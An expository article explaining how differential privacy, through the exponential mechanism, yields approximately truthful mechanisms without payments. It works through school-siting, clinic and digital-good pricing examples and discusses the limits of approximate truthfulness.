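# Truthful Mechanisms Without Money for Arbitrary Objectives, Using Differential Privacy

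## What truthful mechanisms can achieve without payments

Mechanism design, a branch of economic theory, studies how to reach a good collective decision when the relevant facts are private and the people who know them may lie to influence it. Much of the field relies on payments to keep people honest, but in many problems the decision maker can neither charge nor pay anyone. Nissim, Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz (2010), in *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*, gave a general method for such problems. It uses differential privacy, a definition from computer science that limits how much one person's data can affect the result of a computation.

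*Privacy as a Tool for Mechanism Design* (Roth, 2014) teaches the method with the example of a city that wants to build two schools along one long street and must choose the sites from residents' reported addresses. The city is the *planner* and the residents are the n *agents*. An agent's *type* is her private information, here her address. Each possible pair of sites is an *alternative*. A *mechanism* is a rule, possibly random, that turns the agents' reports into an alternative. The planner wants to maximise an *objective function* F, which gives a number between 0 and 1 for each combination of the agents' types and an alternative. Here F could be one minus the average walk to the nearest school, measured as a fraction of the street's length. F need not measure the agents' welfare. For example, a seller who sets a price from buyers' reports usually wants to maximise revenue.

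If the city believes the reports and picks the pair of sites with the highest F, a resident can gain by lying. Suppose that 98 residents live at the centre of the street, one lives a kilometre to the west and one a kilometre to the east. The best plan puts one school at the centre and the other at either outlying house. Suppose the city chooses the western one, so the eastern resident walks a kilometre. If she reports an address 1.5 kilometres east of the centre, the best plan for the reported addresses puts the second school there, and her walk falls to 500 metres.

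A mechanism is *truthful* if reporting her true type is at least as good for each agent as any other report, whatever the others report. Write tᵢ for agent i's true type, bᵢ for another report she could make, b₋ᵢ for the reports of everyone else, M for the mechanism and uᵢ for her utility. The condition is then

E[uᵢ(tᵢ, M(tᵢ, b₋ᵢ))] ≥ E[uᵢ(tᵢ, M(bᵢ, b₋ᵢ))],

where E is the average over the mechanism's own randomness. The mechanism is *strictly truthful* if the inequality is strict for every false report. The difference matters. A city that ignored all reports and drew the sites from a hat would have a truthful mechanism, but its residents would have no reason to prefer the truth to anything else.

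Sometimes an agent cannot judge an alternative from her own type alone. Nissim and colleagues give the example of flat owners buying fire insurance. Owners in the same building share a risk, and each knows something about it that the others do not, so an owner's best report may depend on whether her neighbours have been honest. A weaker condition, *ex-post Nash equilibrium*, covers such cases. It requires truth to be each agent's best report for every possible vector of types, provided the others are truthful. An agent needs to trust the others' honesty but does not need to estimate their types. If her utility depends only on her own type, the two conditions coincide for a mechanism that asks for types, because any reports the others could send are ones that honest agents of some types would send. Nisan proves a general version of this in *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)*.

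If a protocol gives each agent a strategy that is best whatever the others do, the planner can instead ask the agents for their types and play those strategies on their behalf. The outcome is the same, and the agents have no reason to misreport. Nisan's chapter presents this as the revelation principle. Any limit on truthful mechanisms therefore also applies to every such protocol, however elaborate.

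### The impossibility theorems

Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and Mark Satterthwaite independently found the basic limit. Suppose a deterministic rule picks an alternative from the agents' rankings, every ranking is possible, and there are at least three alternatives the rule can select. If the rule is truthful, it is dictatorial, meaning that one fixed agent always gets her favourite among those alternatives. The result fails with two alternatives, since majority voting between them is truthful and not dictatorial.

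Nisan derives the theorem from Kenneth Arrow's earlier result on combining rankings. If one agent's new report moves the outcome of a truthful rule from a to b, her old ranking must have put a above b and her new one b above a. Otherwise she could gain by lying in one of the two situations. Such a rule defines a ranking for the whole group, in which a is above b if the rule selects a when both are moved to the top of everyone's list. This ranking respects unanimity, and its order of a and b depends only on how individuals order those two. Arrow proved that, with three or more alternatives, only a dictatorship has both properties.

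Randomization helps only to a limited extent. *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (Gibbard, 1977) shows that every truthful rule for turning rankings without ties into probabilities over the alternatives is a lottery among rules that either depend on a single agent's ballot or confine the outcome to a fixed pair of alternatives. One example is to draw a ballot at random and choose its top alternative. Suppose that 50 per cent of voters rank a first, 30 per cent b and 20 per cent c, and that the planner wants as many as possible to get their first choice. Choosing a would satisfy 50 per cent, while the random ballot satisfies 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2², or 38 per cent, on average. This gap does not shrink as the number of voters grows. The other lotteries that the theorem allows have the same weakness for some set of preferences. A planner willing to accept a small loss in F therefore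 also needs a problem with more structure than a bare vote.

With payments, a mechanism can be truthful and maximise one particular objective, the sum of the agents' valuations. Suppose that each agent i values alternative a at vᵢ(a), in units of money, and that her utility is this value minus what she pays. A Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism selects the alternative with the largest sum of reported valuations. It charges agent i an amount hᵢ that does not depend on her report, minus the sum of the other agents' reported valuations for the selected alternative. Her utility is therefore her own value plus the others' reported valuations, minus hᵢ. Reporting honestly maximises her utility because the planner then maximises the same sum. The usual choice of hᵢ is the highest total the others could have had without her, so she pays for the loss she causes them. For example, if one resident values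 site A at 6 and site B at 0, while two neighbours value A at 0 and B at 4 and 1, the planner picks A and charges her 5. If A were worth only 4 to her, lying to get it would still cost her 5, which is more than it is worth to her.

The device works because the payments add up to the planner's own objective, and this requires the objective to be a sum of valuations. Kevin Roberts proved in 1979 how little else is possible. Mishra and Sen (2010), in *Roberts' Theorem with Neutrality*, describe his result as the counterpart of Gibbard and Satterthwaite's for agents who can pay. Let there be at least three alternatives, each of which the rule selects for some reports, and let every valuation be possible. Then any rule that some system of payments makes truthful selects the alternative that maximises

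λ₁v₁(a) + … + λₙvₙ(a) + c(a)

for fixed weights λᵢ, none negative and not all zero, and fixed constants c(a). The planner can count some agents for more than others and can favour particular alternatives. Putting all the weight on one agent gives a dictator again. Revenue, equality and the shortest longest walk do not have this form.

Nissim and colleagues describe this result broadly, as a proof that no mechanism like Vickrey–Clarke–Groves exists for other objectives. That is true when agents can have any valuation, but not for some narrower problems. Mishra and Sen give an example with two agents, three alternatives and valuations between 0 and 1, in which payments make a rule outside Roberts' family truthful. Nisan shows that if a single number describes each agent, such as her value for winning, payments can do the same for a rule that maximises the smallest value. These exceptions also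 need payments, so they don't help a city that cannot charge for an address.

### Asking for less

A planner who cannot use money has to give something up. Procaccia and Tennenholtz, in *Approximate Mechanism Design Without Money*, mention that payments can face ethical objections in politics, legal objections in organ donation, and practical difficulties on the internet.

Much of economics uses a weaker solution concept. In a Bayes–Nash equilibrium, agents share a known probability distribution over types, and each agent's strategy need only be best on average over the others' possible types. This lets a planner do more, but the guarantee depends on the assumption about what agents believe.

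Another approach is to restrict the preferences agents may have. Gibbard and Satterthwaite assume that agents may have any preferences, but a resident of a street who wants a school nearby likes a site less the further it is from her house in either direction. Hervé Moulin studied such preferences, called single-peaked, in 1980. To place one school, the planner can collect the residents' addresses and build at the median. A resident to the left of the median can move it only by claiming to live to the right of it, which pushes the school further from her. The median also minimises the total distance walked, so this mechanism is truthful and exactly optimal without payments.

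This success depends on the objective. If the city instead wants to minimize the longest walk, the best site is the midpoint between the two outermost residents. If they live at 0 and 1, the school goes to 1/2, and the resident at 1 can bring it to her door by claiming to live at 2. Payments would fix this. Procaccia and Tennenholtz note that the city could charge each resident the distance between the midpoint computed with her address and the midpoint computed without it. Her walk plus her payment is then at least the distance from her house to the midpoint computed without her, and equals that distance if she tells the truth.

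In work first presented in 2009, Procaccia and Tennenholtz proposed accepting a worse outcome in place of using payments, and measuring how much worse it is. If the school goes to the leftmost reported address, the mechanism is truthful and the longest walk is at most twice the optimum. No deterministic truthful mechanism can guarantee a smaller factor. Suppose one did, and residents live at 0 and 1. The school lands at some point y, and by symmetry we may take y to be at least 1/2. Now let the second resident live at y instead of 1. The optimal longest walk is y/2, so the mechanism must place the school strictly between 0 and y. But the second resident can report 1 and bring the school to y, where she lives, so the mechanism is not truthful. Randomness lowers the factor to 3/2 if the planner builds at the leftmost address with probability 1/4, at the rightmost with probability 1/4 and at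 the midpoint otherwise. Procaccia and Tennenholtz proved that this is the best possible factor for randomized truthful mechanisms.

Neither bound improves as the population grows. The arguments still hold with any number of additional residents at 1/2, because a single person at the end of the street still determines the longest walk. Finding good ratios also takes new ideas for each problem. With two schools, even the total distance becomes hard to minimise truthfully, and Nissim and colleagues complain that small changes to the model have required different techniques.

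Virtual implementation is far more general. Hitoshi Matsushima began this work in 1988, and Abreu and Sen developed it in *Virtual Implementation in Nash Equilibrium* (1991). They treat outcomes as lotteries over alternatives. A function from preferences to lotteries is virtually implementable if, for every ε > 0, there is a game whose only equilibrium outcome lies within ε of the function's value, whatever the agents' preferences. Abreu and Sen found that every such function is virtually implementable when there are at least three agents and preferences meet mild conditions. *Virtual Implementation in Iteratively Undominated Strategies* (Abreu and Matsushima, 1992) reaches similar results without assuming equilibrium play. It assumes only that agents discard strategies that another strategy always beats, then those that become inferior as a result, and so on.

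These theorems assume that the agents know one another's preferences and the planner does not. The planner can then check one agent's report against another's, which is impossible with residents who do not know each other's addresses. For private information, Duggan (1997), in *Virtual Bayesian Implementation*, found that a function can be approximated arbitrarily closely only if it is already incentive compatible, meaning that agents would not gain on average by lying if the planner simply applied it. If agents cannot gain by lying to a mechanism that comes within ε of the function, then they can gain at most on the order of ε by lying under the function itself. Since this holds for every ε, the gain is zero. A rule that rewards lying, like the city's rule for placing two schools, therefore cannot be approximated this way for a population of fixed size. Nissim and colleagues need a large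 population, but they can start from objectives whose exact maximisation would reward lying.

### Agents with little influence

Economists had long known that agents in a large population can have little to gain by lying. John Roberts and Andrew Postlewaite studied the incentive to take prices as given in large exchange economies in 1976. Later work extended the idea to auctions, to markets where many buyers and sellers submit bids, and, in a 2007 paper by Nabil Al-Najjar and Rann Smorodinsky, to exchange under private information. In a market with a single clearing price, a buyer who understates her value gains only if her bid moves the price. With many traders, her bid seldom moves the price, and then only slightly, and she risks missing a purchase she would have liked. Al-Najjar and Smorodinsky had also shown in 2000 how to bound agents' average influence on a collective outcome and the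 number of agents who can have much influence.

Small individual influence can hurt the planner by encouraging free riding. Mailath and Postlewaite showed in 1990 that if no one's contribution makes much difference to whether a public good is provided, everyone has a reason to understate what it is worth to them.

According to Nissim and colleagues, the mechanisms in this literature aim at the sum of agents' valuations and are of no use for other objectives. That is natural for markets, where trade at a common price moves goods to those who value them most. This happens without any planner's objective, so the procedure has no step where a different F could be inserted. If a planner instead selects the alternative that does best on F, having many agents no longer prevents manipulation. Even with a million residents at the centre of the street instead of 98, the resident to the east can still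 move the second school by giving a false address. Her report hardly affects F for any given pair of sites, since she is one of a million in the average, but it decides which pair is chosen. Large numbers therefore help only if the mechanism itself limits how much each report affects the choice.

Nissim and colleagues proved that a planner can make truthful reporting an ex-post Nash equilibrium without payments while losing at most an amount of order √(ln n / n) in the expected value of F. The result assumes that there are finitely many types and alternatives, that any two types of an agent would respond differently to at least one alternative, and that changing one agent's type changes F by at most a constant divided by n under any given alternative. If each agent's best response to an alternative depends only on her own type, the same mechanism is strictly truthful.

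## How differential privacy limits the gain from lying

Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith defined differential privacy in 2006 so that an agency could use personal records to publish statistics about a population without revealing much about any one person. The definition requires that any published result would have been almost as likely if one person's record had been different. When a planner bases a choice on agents' reports, the same requirement limits how much each agent can influence that choice.

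A mechanism M is *ε-differentially private* if, for every alternative s and any two lists of reports b and b′ that differ in one agent's report,

Pr[M(b) = s] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(b′) = s].

The designer chooses ε > 0. For small ε, the factor e^ε is close to 1 + ε. With ε = 0.01, an agent who changes her report can raise the probability of an alternative from 0.5 to at most about 0.505, or from 0.001 to at most about 0.00101. Because the bound also holds with b and b′ swapped, she cannot lower a probability by more than about 1 per cent of its value. These bounds hold whatever the other agents report.

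A mechanism that meets this condition must choose at random unless it ignores the reports. If a deterministic mechanism chooses different alternatives for two lists of reports, we can turn one list into the other by changing one report at a time. At some step the chosen alternative changes, so changing a single report lowers the old alternative's probability from 1 to 0, which no factor e^ε allows. By the same argument, any alternative that is possible for some reports is possible for all reports, so the planner always runs some risk of a poor outcome.

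### From probabilities to utilities

An agent's expected utility is the sum, over all alternatives, of each alternative's probability times its value to her. Suppose her utility always lies between 0 and 1. Let U be her expected utility if she reports truthfully and U′ if she lies. Lying raises each probability by a factor of at most e^ε, so U′ ≤ e^ε·U. Her gain U′ − U is then at most (e^ε − 1)·U, which is at most e^ε − 1, and this is less than 2ε when ε is below 1. Exchanging U and U′ in this argument shows that she cannot lose more than this by lying. Nissim and colleagues state that any change of report moves an agent's expected utility by less than 2ε.

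Roth (2014), in *Intro to Differential Privacy for Game Theorists, and Digital Goods Auctions*, gets a smaller bound on the gain from the same inequality, written as U ≥ e^(−ε)·U′. Since e^(−ε) is at least 1 − ε and U′ is at most 1, U is at least U′ − ε, so an agent gains at most ε by lying. A mechanism with this property is *approximately truthful*, meaning that no agent can gain more than a small stated amount by misreporting. Roth also shows that differential privacy is equivalent to the inequality holding for every non-negative utility function. To see why, take an agent who gets utility 1 from a set of alternatives and 0 from all others. Her expected utility is the probability of that set, so a limit on the utility is also a limit on the probability.

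This argument requires non-negative utilities. As Roth points out, an agent whose possible gains and losses cancel has an expected utility of 0, and multiplying 0 by e^ε still gives 0, so the bound would rule out any gain from lying even where one is possible. If her utility has a lower limit, we can add a constant to make it non-negative, but the bound on her gain then depends on how much is at stake. For example, if the choice of a school site could change the value of a resident's house by up to £50,000, a mechanism with ε = 0.01 limits her expected gain from lying to about £500, or 1 per cent of the stake, which may still be enough to tempt her.

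An agent's report must also matter only through the alternative that the mechanism selects. Suppose the city chose its school sites privately and then assigned each resident to the school nearest her reported address. A false address could change which school she was assigned, however small ε was. Nissim and colleagues therefore apply the definition only to mechanisms that let agents react to the alternative as they like, for instance by using whichever school they prefer. When an agent needs to know the others' types to react well, as with the flat owners who buy fire insurance, their mechanism publishes all the reports. This is acceptable because the planner needs only to limit each report's influence, not to keep the reports secret as a private database would.

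### The exponential mechanism

A planner who ignored the reports and chose an alternative at random would satisfy differential privacy with ε = 0, so the difficulty is to combine a small ε with a high value of the objective F. Frank McSherry and Kunal Talwar found a general way to do this in *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* (2007). Earlier private methods mostly computed a number and added random noise to it, which does not suit a seller who must set a price. If every buyer values a good at exactly £5, a price of £5 sells to everyone and a price of £5.01 sells to no one, so a little noise can eliminate all the revenue. McSherry and Talwar instead drew the price at random, with much higher probabilities for prices that would bring in more revenue. Their method doesn't require the outcome to be a number, so it can also choose between pairs of school sites.

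The approach works well if no single agent has much effect on F. Nissim and colleagues call F *d-sensitive* if changing one agent's type changes F(t, s) by at most d/n for every fixed alternative s, where t is the list of all types. If F is the average utility and each agent's utility depends only on her own type, F is 1-sensitive, because changing one type changes one agent's utility by at most 1 and the average by at most 1/n. The seller's average revenue per buyer is also 1-sensitive if buyers know their own values and prices lie between 0 and 1. The longest walk to school is not d-sensitive for any constant d, because a single resident can determine it.

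Sensitivity limits how much one report can change F for a fixed alternative, so even with a d-sensitive F, one report can change which alternative is best, as the false address did for the second school. Suppose 10,000 people live along a street and the city will build one clinic, at site A or site B, which are half the street's length apart. A resident's utility is one minus her walk as a fraction of the street's length, and F is the average utility. One resident lives three quarters of the way from A to B, so her utility is 0.625 for A and 0.875 for B. If she claims to live next door to B, her reported utilities become 0.5 and 1, which lowers F by only 0.0000125 for A and raises it by the same amount for B. But if A leads by 0.00002 when everyone is honest, her lie puts B ahead, and she would gain 0.25 if the city picked the site with the higher F.

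The exponential mechanism gives each alternative s the weight

e^(nεF(t, s)/2d)

and picks it with probability equal to its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. Only differences in F matter, since adding a constant to F multiplies every weight by the same number. A fixed difference in F produces a fixed ratio of probabilities, and the ratio grows rapidly with n.

The mechanism is ε-differentially private because changing one report changes the probability of any s by a factor of at most e^ε. One report changes F(t, s) by at most d/n, so it changes the exponent by at most ε/2 and the weight by a factor of at most e^(ε/2) in either direction. The probability of s is its weight divided by the total weight. At worst, the new report raises the weight of s by a factor of e^(ε/2) and shrinks the total by the same factor, which multiplies the probability by e^ε. The 2 in the exponent accounts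 for both changes.

With ε = 0.01 and d = 1, the exponent in the clinic example is 50 times F. If everyone is honest and A leads by 0.00002, the mechanism picks B with probability 49.975 per cent. The false address raises this to 50.006 per cent, so the resident's expected gain from lying falls from 0.25 to about 0.00008. The city loses almost nothing by randomizing here, because the two sites are nearly equally good. In other cases, the planner's loss depends on how often the mechanism picks the worse alternative when the other is clearly better.

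### What the planner loses

Suppose that F is 0.6 for site A and 0.5 for site B. The weights are e^30 and e^25, so the odds of choosing A over B are e^5 to 1, or about 148 to 1. The mechanism picks B with probability 0.0067, so the expected loss is 0.1 × 0.0067, or about 0.0007. Under the 2ε limit, no one can change her own expected utility by as much as 0.02. The largest possible change is far smaller, since one report can change the gap between the sites by at most 0.0002 and the probability of B by less than 0.0001.

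For the general case, McSherry and Talwar proved a bound that Nissim and colleagues simplify as follows. If all agents report truthfully and n is greater than 2ed/(ε|S|), where |S| is the number of alternatives and e is about 2.718, the expected value of F falls short of its maximum by at most

(4d/nε) · ln(nε|S|/2d).

Let δ be half of the expression above, and call an alternative bad if its F is more than δ below the maximum, and good otherwise. The weight of a bad alternative is at most e^(−nεδ/2d) times the weight of the best alternative, so its probability is at most e^(−nεδ/2d), which equals 2d/(nε|S|) for this δ. There are at most |S| bad alternatives, so the mechanism picks one of them with probability at most 2d/(nε). Because F lies between 0 and 1, the loss is at most δ for a good alternative and at most 1 for a bad one. The expected loss is therefore at most δ + 2d/(nε). The condition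 on n makes the logarithm greater than 1, so 2d/(nε) is less than δ and the expected loss is at most 2δ.

For the clinic the formula gives 0.04 × ln 100, or about 0.18. This is more than 200 times the true loss and more than the difference between the two sites. The bound is loose partly because the proof counts a loss of 1 for every bad alternative, while choosing the worse site here loses only 0.1. But it is loose even for the least favourable values of F. With two alternatives and the same n, ε and d, the expected loss is at most about 0.006, reached when their values of F differ by about 0.026.

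Another short argument gives a better bound on the expected loss. Let λ = nε/2d, let pₛ be the probability of alternative s, and let Z be the total weight. The mechanism's formula gives ln pₛ = λF(t, s) − ln Z. Averaging this over the mechanism's random choice shows that λ times the expected value of F equals ln Z plus the average of ln pₛ. Z is at least the weight of the best alternative, so ln Z is at least λ times the maximum of F. The average of ln pₛ is at least −ln|S|, with equality when all the alternatives are equally likely. The expected loss is therefore at most ln|S|/λ = (2d/nε)·ln|S|, which is 0.014 for the clinic.

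Roth bounds the probability of a bad outcome instead of the average loss. In our notation, for any x, the mechanism picks an alternative that is worse than the best by at least (2d/nε)(ln|S| + x) with probability at most e^(−x). For the clinic, this limits the probability of choosing the worse site to 1.3 per cent, compared with a true value of 0.67 per cent. A planner with figures like these can rely on the mechanism much more than they would expect from the value of 0.18. The looser bound still correctly shows that the loss vanishes as n grows and rises only logarithmically with the number of alternatives.

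A smaller ε reduces the agents' incentive to lie but increases the planner's expected loss. If the city lowers ε from 0.01 to 0.001, the limit on the gain from lying falls from 0.02 to 0.002, but the odds in favour of the better site fall from 148 to 1 to about 1.6 to 1, and the expected loss rises to 0.038. A larger population makes this trade-off less severe because the exponent depends on the product nε. With a million residents and ε = 0.001, the mechanism almost never picks the worse site, and even the loose bound on the loss is below 0.03. Roth suggests setting ε to 1/√n, so that the possible gain from lying and the loss per agent both tend to zero as n grows. Nissim and colleagues add that the loss vanishes even if the number of alternatives grows with n, provided that it grows more slowly than exponentially and that d/ε grows more slowly than n.

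### Any utility function, coalitions and repeated use

McSherry and Talwar also claimed that, for any differentially private mechanism, the limit on the gain from lying holds for arbitrary utility functions. Avigad (2008), in slides on *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*, states the theorem that truth-telling is within e^ε − 1 of the best strategy for any utility between 0 and 1 that depends on the outcome. The planner doesn't need to know or ask what the agents want, whereas a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism needs every agent's valuation. McSherry (2007), in a talk of the same title, noted that agents' utilities may include externalities. For example, a resident may care how far her friends walk to the clinic or how the clinic will affect her rent, and the same limit applies.

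Their second claim is that these mechanisms resist coalitions, which ordinary truthfulness does not guarantee. In the earlier Vickrey–Clarke–Groves example, one resident values site A at 6 and two neighbours value site B at 4 and 1, so honest reports lead the planner to pick A. But if the neighbours each claim that B is worth 7, the planner picks B and charges them nothing, since B would have won even if either one had been absent. Neither neighbour could gain by lying alone.

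A private mechanism also limits how much a group can gain by lying. Suppose that k agents change their reports. If we make the changes one at a time, each multiplies the probability of any alternative by at most e^ε, so together they multiply it by at most e^(kε). The argument about utilities then holds with kε in place of ε, so no member's expected utility can rise by more than 1 − e^(−kε), which is at most kε. For ten residents and ε = 0.01, the gain is at most 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 0.095.

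Side payments within the group do not help, as Avigad notes. The factor e^(kε) also limits the sum of the members' utilities, and payments between members leave that sum unchanged. Ten residents can therefore gain at most about 0.95 in total, or an average of 0.095 each, however they divide it. The protection weakens as groups grow, and it is of little use once k approaches 1/ε. In the clinic example, a hundred residents acting together are only 1 per cent of the population, but the limit on each member's gain is 0.63.

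If a planner runs several private mechanisms on the same agents, with parameters ε₁, ε₂ and so on, the whole series is differentially private with a parameter equal to their sum. The probability of a series of outcomes is the product of each outcome's probability given the earlier ones. Changing one agent's data multiplies these probabilities by at most e^(ε₁), e^(ε₂) and so on, and multiplying those factors adds their exponents. If a city uses residents' addresses to place a school, a clinic and a library, with ε = 0.01 each time, each resident's influence on the three decisions together is limited to ε = 0.03. After a hundred such decisions the sum is 1 and the guarantee is weak.

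McSherry and Talwar applied their method to an auction of a digital good, which the seller can copy at no cost. Roth's version draws a price with the exponential mechanism and sells to each bidder whose reported value is at least that price. A bidder's report now affects both the price and whether she gets the good, so the earlier argument needs an extra step. At any given price, a bidder who reports honestly buys exactly when she would choose to. Lying can help her only by changing the price, so she still cannot gain more than ε.

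With high probability, this auction's revenue is within order (ln n)/ε of the revenue from the best single price. Roth compares this with an exactly truthful auction by Maria-Florina Balcan and colleagues, which loses revenue of order √n. For a constant ε, the private auction loses much less. But if the seller sets ε to 1/√n so that the gain from lying vanishes as the market grows, the loss is of order √n·ln n, slightly worse than that of the exactly truthful auction.

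### Other private mechanisms

Nissim and colleagues use only two properties of the exponential mechanism: agents are nearly indifferent between all reports, and the result is nearly optimal if they are honest. Other private mechanisms with these properties would also work, and the authors mention three techniques for building them.

One way to make a mechanism differentially private is to add noise scaled to *global sensitivity*, the most that one report can change the quantity the planner computes. Suppose a planner wants to set a level to the average of n = 10,000 reports, each between 0 and 1. One report can move the average by at most 1/n = 1/10,000. If the planner adds random noise x with probability density proportional to e^(−nε|x|), shifting the average by 1/n changes the density at any point by a factor of at most e^ε, as differential privacy requires. With ε = 0.01, the noise has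 an average size of 0.01.

Global sensitivity can be much larger than the effect a false report has on the actual data. If half the residents live at one end of a street and half at the other, a single false address can move the median from one end to the other, so the global sensitivity of the median is the whole length of the street. If the residents are spread evenly, a false address moves the median by only about one ten-thousandth of that length. The planner can't scale the noise to this smaller figure, because one report may change the figure a great deal, and the amount of noise would reveal something about that report. *Smooth sensitivity* is an upper limit on the figure, and this limit changes only slightly when one report changes, so the planner can safely scale the noise to it.

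The third technique, sample and aggregate, suits calculations whose sensitivity is hard to work out. The planner divides the reports into groups, does the calculation for each group and combines the answers with a private rule. Each agent affects only one group's answer, so the planner needs to know only how sensitive the combining rule is.

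## Why a small gain from lying still undermines the outcome

Under the exponential mechanism, no agent can gain more than about ε by lying, but Nissim and colleagues gave three reasons why a planner should not rely on this guarantee alone. First, the planner has no guidance on how to choose ε. Second, agents have as little reason to tell the truth as to lie. Third, in some problems the best strategy is to lie, so agents who pursue even tiny gains will all lie.

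### Choosing ε

A smaller ε reduces what agents can gain by lying but increases the planner's expected loss. The best ε depends on how small a gain agents will ignore. Nissim and colleagues object that McSherry and Talwar's model has no way to weigh the two effects against each other.

Setting ε to 1/√n, as Roth suggests, makes both quantities vanish as the population grows. But so does setting it to n raised to any other power between −1 and 0, so this requirement does not determine ε for a given population size. If agents act on any gain at all, there may be no positive ε small enough.

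### Every report is almost as good as the truth

A truthful mechanism makes honest reporting a *dominant* strategy, while an approximately truthful one makes it only *approximately dominant*. Pai and Roth (2018), in *Privacy and Mechanism Design*, credit Nissim and colleagues with pointing out that differential privacy makes every other report approximately dominant too, because it limits both what an agent can gain and what she can lose by changing her report.

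For example, when F is 0.6 for clinic site A and 0.5 for site B, one resident's report changes the probability of choosing the worse site by less than 0.0001, so she loses almost nothing by typing in a random address. Suppose that half the residents, spread along the whole street, do this, and that random addresses favour neither site. The gap in F calculated from the reports shrinks from 0.1 to about 0.05, and the probability of building at the worse site rises from 0.7 per cent to about 7.6 per cent, although no resident's own careless report made a noticeable difference to her.

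### When lying is the best strategy

In the clinic example, a careless resident has no reason to prefer one false address to another. Nissim and colleagues' pricing example is worse for the planner because every agent has a reason to make the same false report. A seller offers a digital good to n buyers, who each want one copy and value it at either 0.5 + μ or 1 + μ, where μ is between 0 and 0.5. The seller can charge 0.5 or 1 and wants to maximise F, the average revenue per buyer. Everyone buys at 0.5, so F is 0.5. Only the high-value buyers buy at 1, so F is k/n, where k is the number of buyers who report the high value.

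One report changes F by at most 1/n, so the exponential mechanism gives each price the weight e^(nεF/2). The odds of price 1 against price 0.5 are therefore

e^((ε/2)(k − n/2)) to 1.

Each buyer who reports the low value instead of the high one multiplies these odds by e^(−ε/2), whatever the others report. This benefits a high-value buyer, who keeps 0.5 + μ if the price is 0.5 and only μ if it is 1. It also benefits a low-value buyer, who keeps μ at the lower price and does not buy at the higher one. Every buyer therefore does strictly better by reporting the low value.

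Suppose that all 10,000 buyers have the high value, with μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01. The table shows what happens as more of them lie. The last column gives the expected gain to one more buyer who switches from telling the truth to lying.

| Buyers who report honestly | Probability of price 1 | Revenue per buyer | Gain from one more lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | almost 1 | 1.00 | below 10⁻¹³ |
| 6,000 | 0.993 | 0.997 | 0.000017 |
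| 5,000 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.000625 |
| 4,000 | 0.007 | 0.503 | 0.000017 |
| 0 | almost 0 | 0.50 | – |

If everyone lies, the seller earns half of what was possible. A single lie gains a buyer at most about ε/16, far below the general limit, but the gain is always positive, however small ε is. A smaller ε does raise revenue when everyone lies, but only because the price then depends less on the reports. With ε = 0.0001, the seller earns about 0.72 per buyer, less than the 0.75 she would earn by ignoring the reports and tossing a coin to set the price.

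Xiao (2012), in *Is Privacy Compatible with Truthfulness?*, called this example "somewhat artificial" because no truthful mechanism does well in it. We can show that none does well among mechanisms that set one price and let buyers choose whether to buy. All buyers prefer the lower price, so if one of the two reports made it more likely, every buyer would make that report whether or not it was true. A truthful mechanism must therefore ignore the reports. If it charges 1 with probability x, it loses 0.5(1 − x) per buyer when everyone has the high value and 0.5x when everyone has the low value, so one of these losses is at least 0.25.

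In Xiao's own example, a planner places one facility on a line to minimise the total distance that people travel. Building at the median of the reported addresses is truthful and achieves this minimum, but Xiao proved that the exponential mechanism is not truthful here for any ε > 0. Unlike the median, the exponential mechanism takes account of how far each address is from each possible site, so exaggerating can help. For example, suppose the line runs from 0 to 1 and ε is so small that the facility is almost equally likely to land anywhere. A resident at 0.6 then has a shorter walk on average if she claims to live at 0.8. The false address makes sites near 0 less likely, which helps her more than the other changes in the probabilities hurt her.

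### Are such small gains worth taking?

Roth (2011), in *Differential Privacy and Mechanism Design*, asks why agents should not act on even a small incentive to lie. He suggests two answers: lying may have a small downside of its own, such as guilt, or the profitable lie may be hard to find. Leung and Lui (2012), in *Bayesian Mechanism Design with Efficiency, Privacy, and Approximate Truthfulness*, give the same two reasons to think people will often be honest when they have little to gain from lying. They cite McSherry and Talwar's paper among several earlier works that assume this.

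In the pricing example, a little guilt would be enough to keep buyers honest. If the two prices are £50 and £100 and ε is 0.01, a buyer gains at most about 6p by lying, whatever the others do. If every buyer would give up 7p to avoid lying, they all report honestly and the seller earns nearly the maximum.

Buyers can find a profitable lie more easily than residents can. A resident who wants to influence the choice of school sites may need to know where other people live, but a buyer can always gain by claiming the low value, without knowing anything about the other buyers. Buyers also have a strong common interest in lying. If they all have the high value and all lie, each saves £50, so a consumer group would have good reason to advise them to lie. Differential privacy protects the seller from small coalitions but not from one that includes most of the buyers.

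The defence also assumes that guilt is the only small consideration outside the model. Chen, Chong and colleagues (2012), in *Truthful Mechanisms for Agents that Value Privacy*, point out that differential privacy makes the gain from telling the truth as small as the gain from lying, so agents may lie to protect their privacy. A resident may not want the city to know where she lives. Differential privacy limits what others can learn about her from the choice of site, but the city still sees her report. If giving a false address lowers her expected utility by less than 0.0001, a very slight wish for privacy is enough to make her give one.

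An agent who slightly dislikes lying will therefore report honestly, unless their wish for privacy is slightly stronger. A planner who relies on approximate truthfulness has to guess which motive is stronger, and this may differ between agents. To avoid guessing, the planner needs a mechanism that makes agents lose more by lying.

### Making purchases binding

One way to do this is to hold buyers to what they report, as in Roth's digital goods auction, where a bidder must buy if her reported value is at least the price and cannot buy otherwise. Roth notes that auctions usually bind bidders this way. Honest reporting remains approximately dominant, but some false reports no longer are. In Pai and Roth's example, a buyer who overstates her value may have to pay more than the good is worth to her. A buyer who understates her value may miss a purchase she would have liked.

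In the example with two values, a low-value buyer has no reason to report the high value if purchases are binding. Reporting the high value makes price 1 more likely and obliges her to buy at that price, at a loss of 0.5 − μ.

For a high-value buyer, let p be the probability of price 1 if she is honest and p′ the probability if she reports the low value. If she is honest, she always buys, and her expected utility is 0.5 + μ − 0.5p. If she lies, she gets the good only at the lower price, and her expected utility is (1 − p′)(0.5 + μ). The lie is therefore better only if

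p/p′ > 1 + 2μ.

Differential privacy guarantees that p/p′ is at most e^ε, so honesty is strictly better whenever 1 + 2μ > e^ε, or roughly when μ > ε/2. For the exponential mechanism with these two prices, the ratio is always below e^(ε/2), so a μ of about ε/4 is enough, which is about 0.0025 when ε = 0.01. When μ is 0.1, binding purchases therefore make honesty strictly dominant for everyone, and the seller earns close to the maximum instead of half of it.

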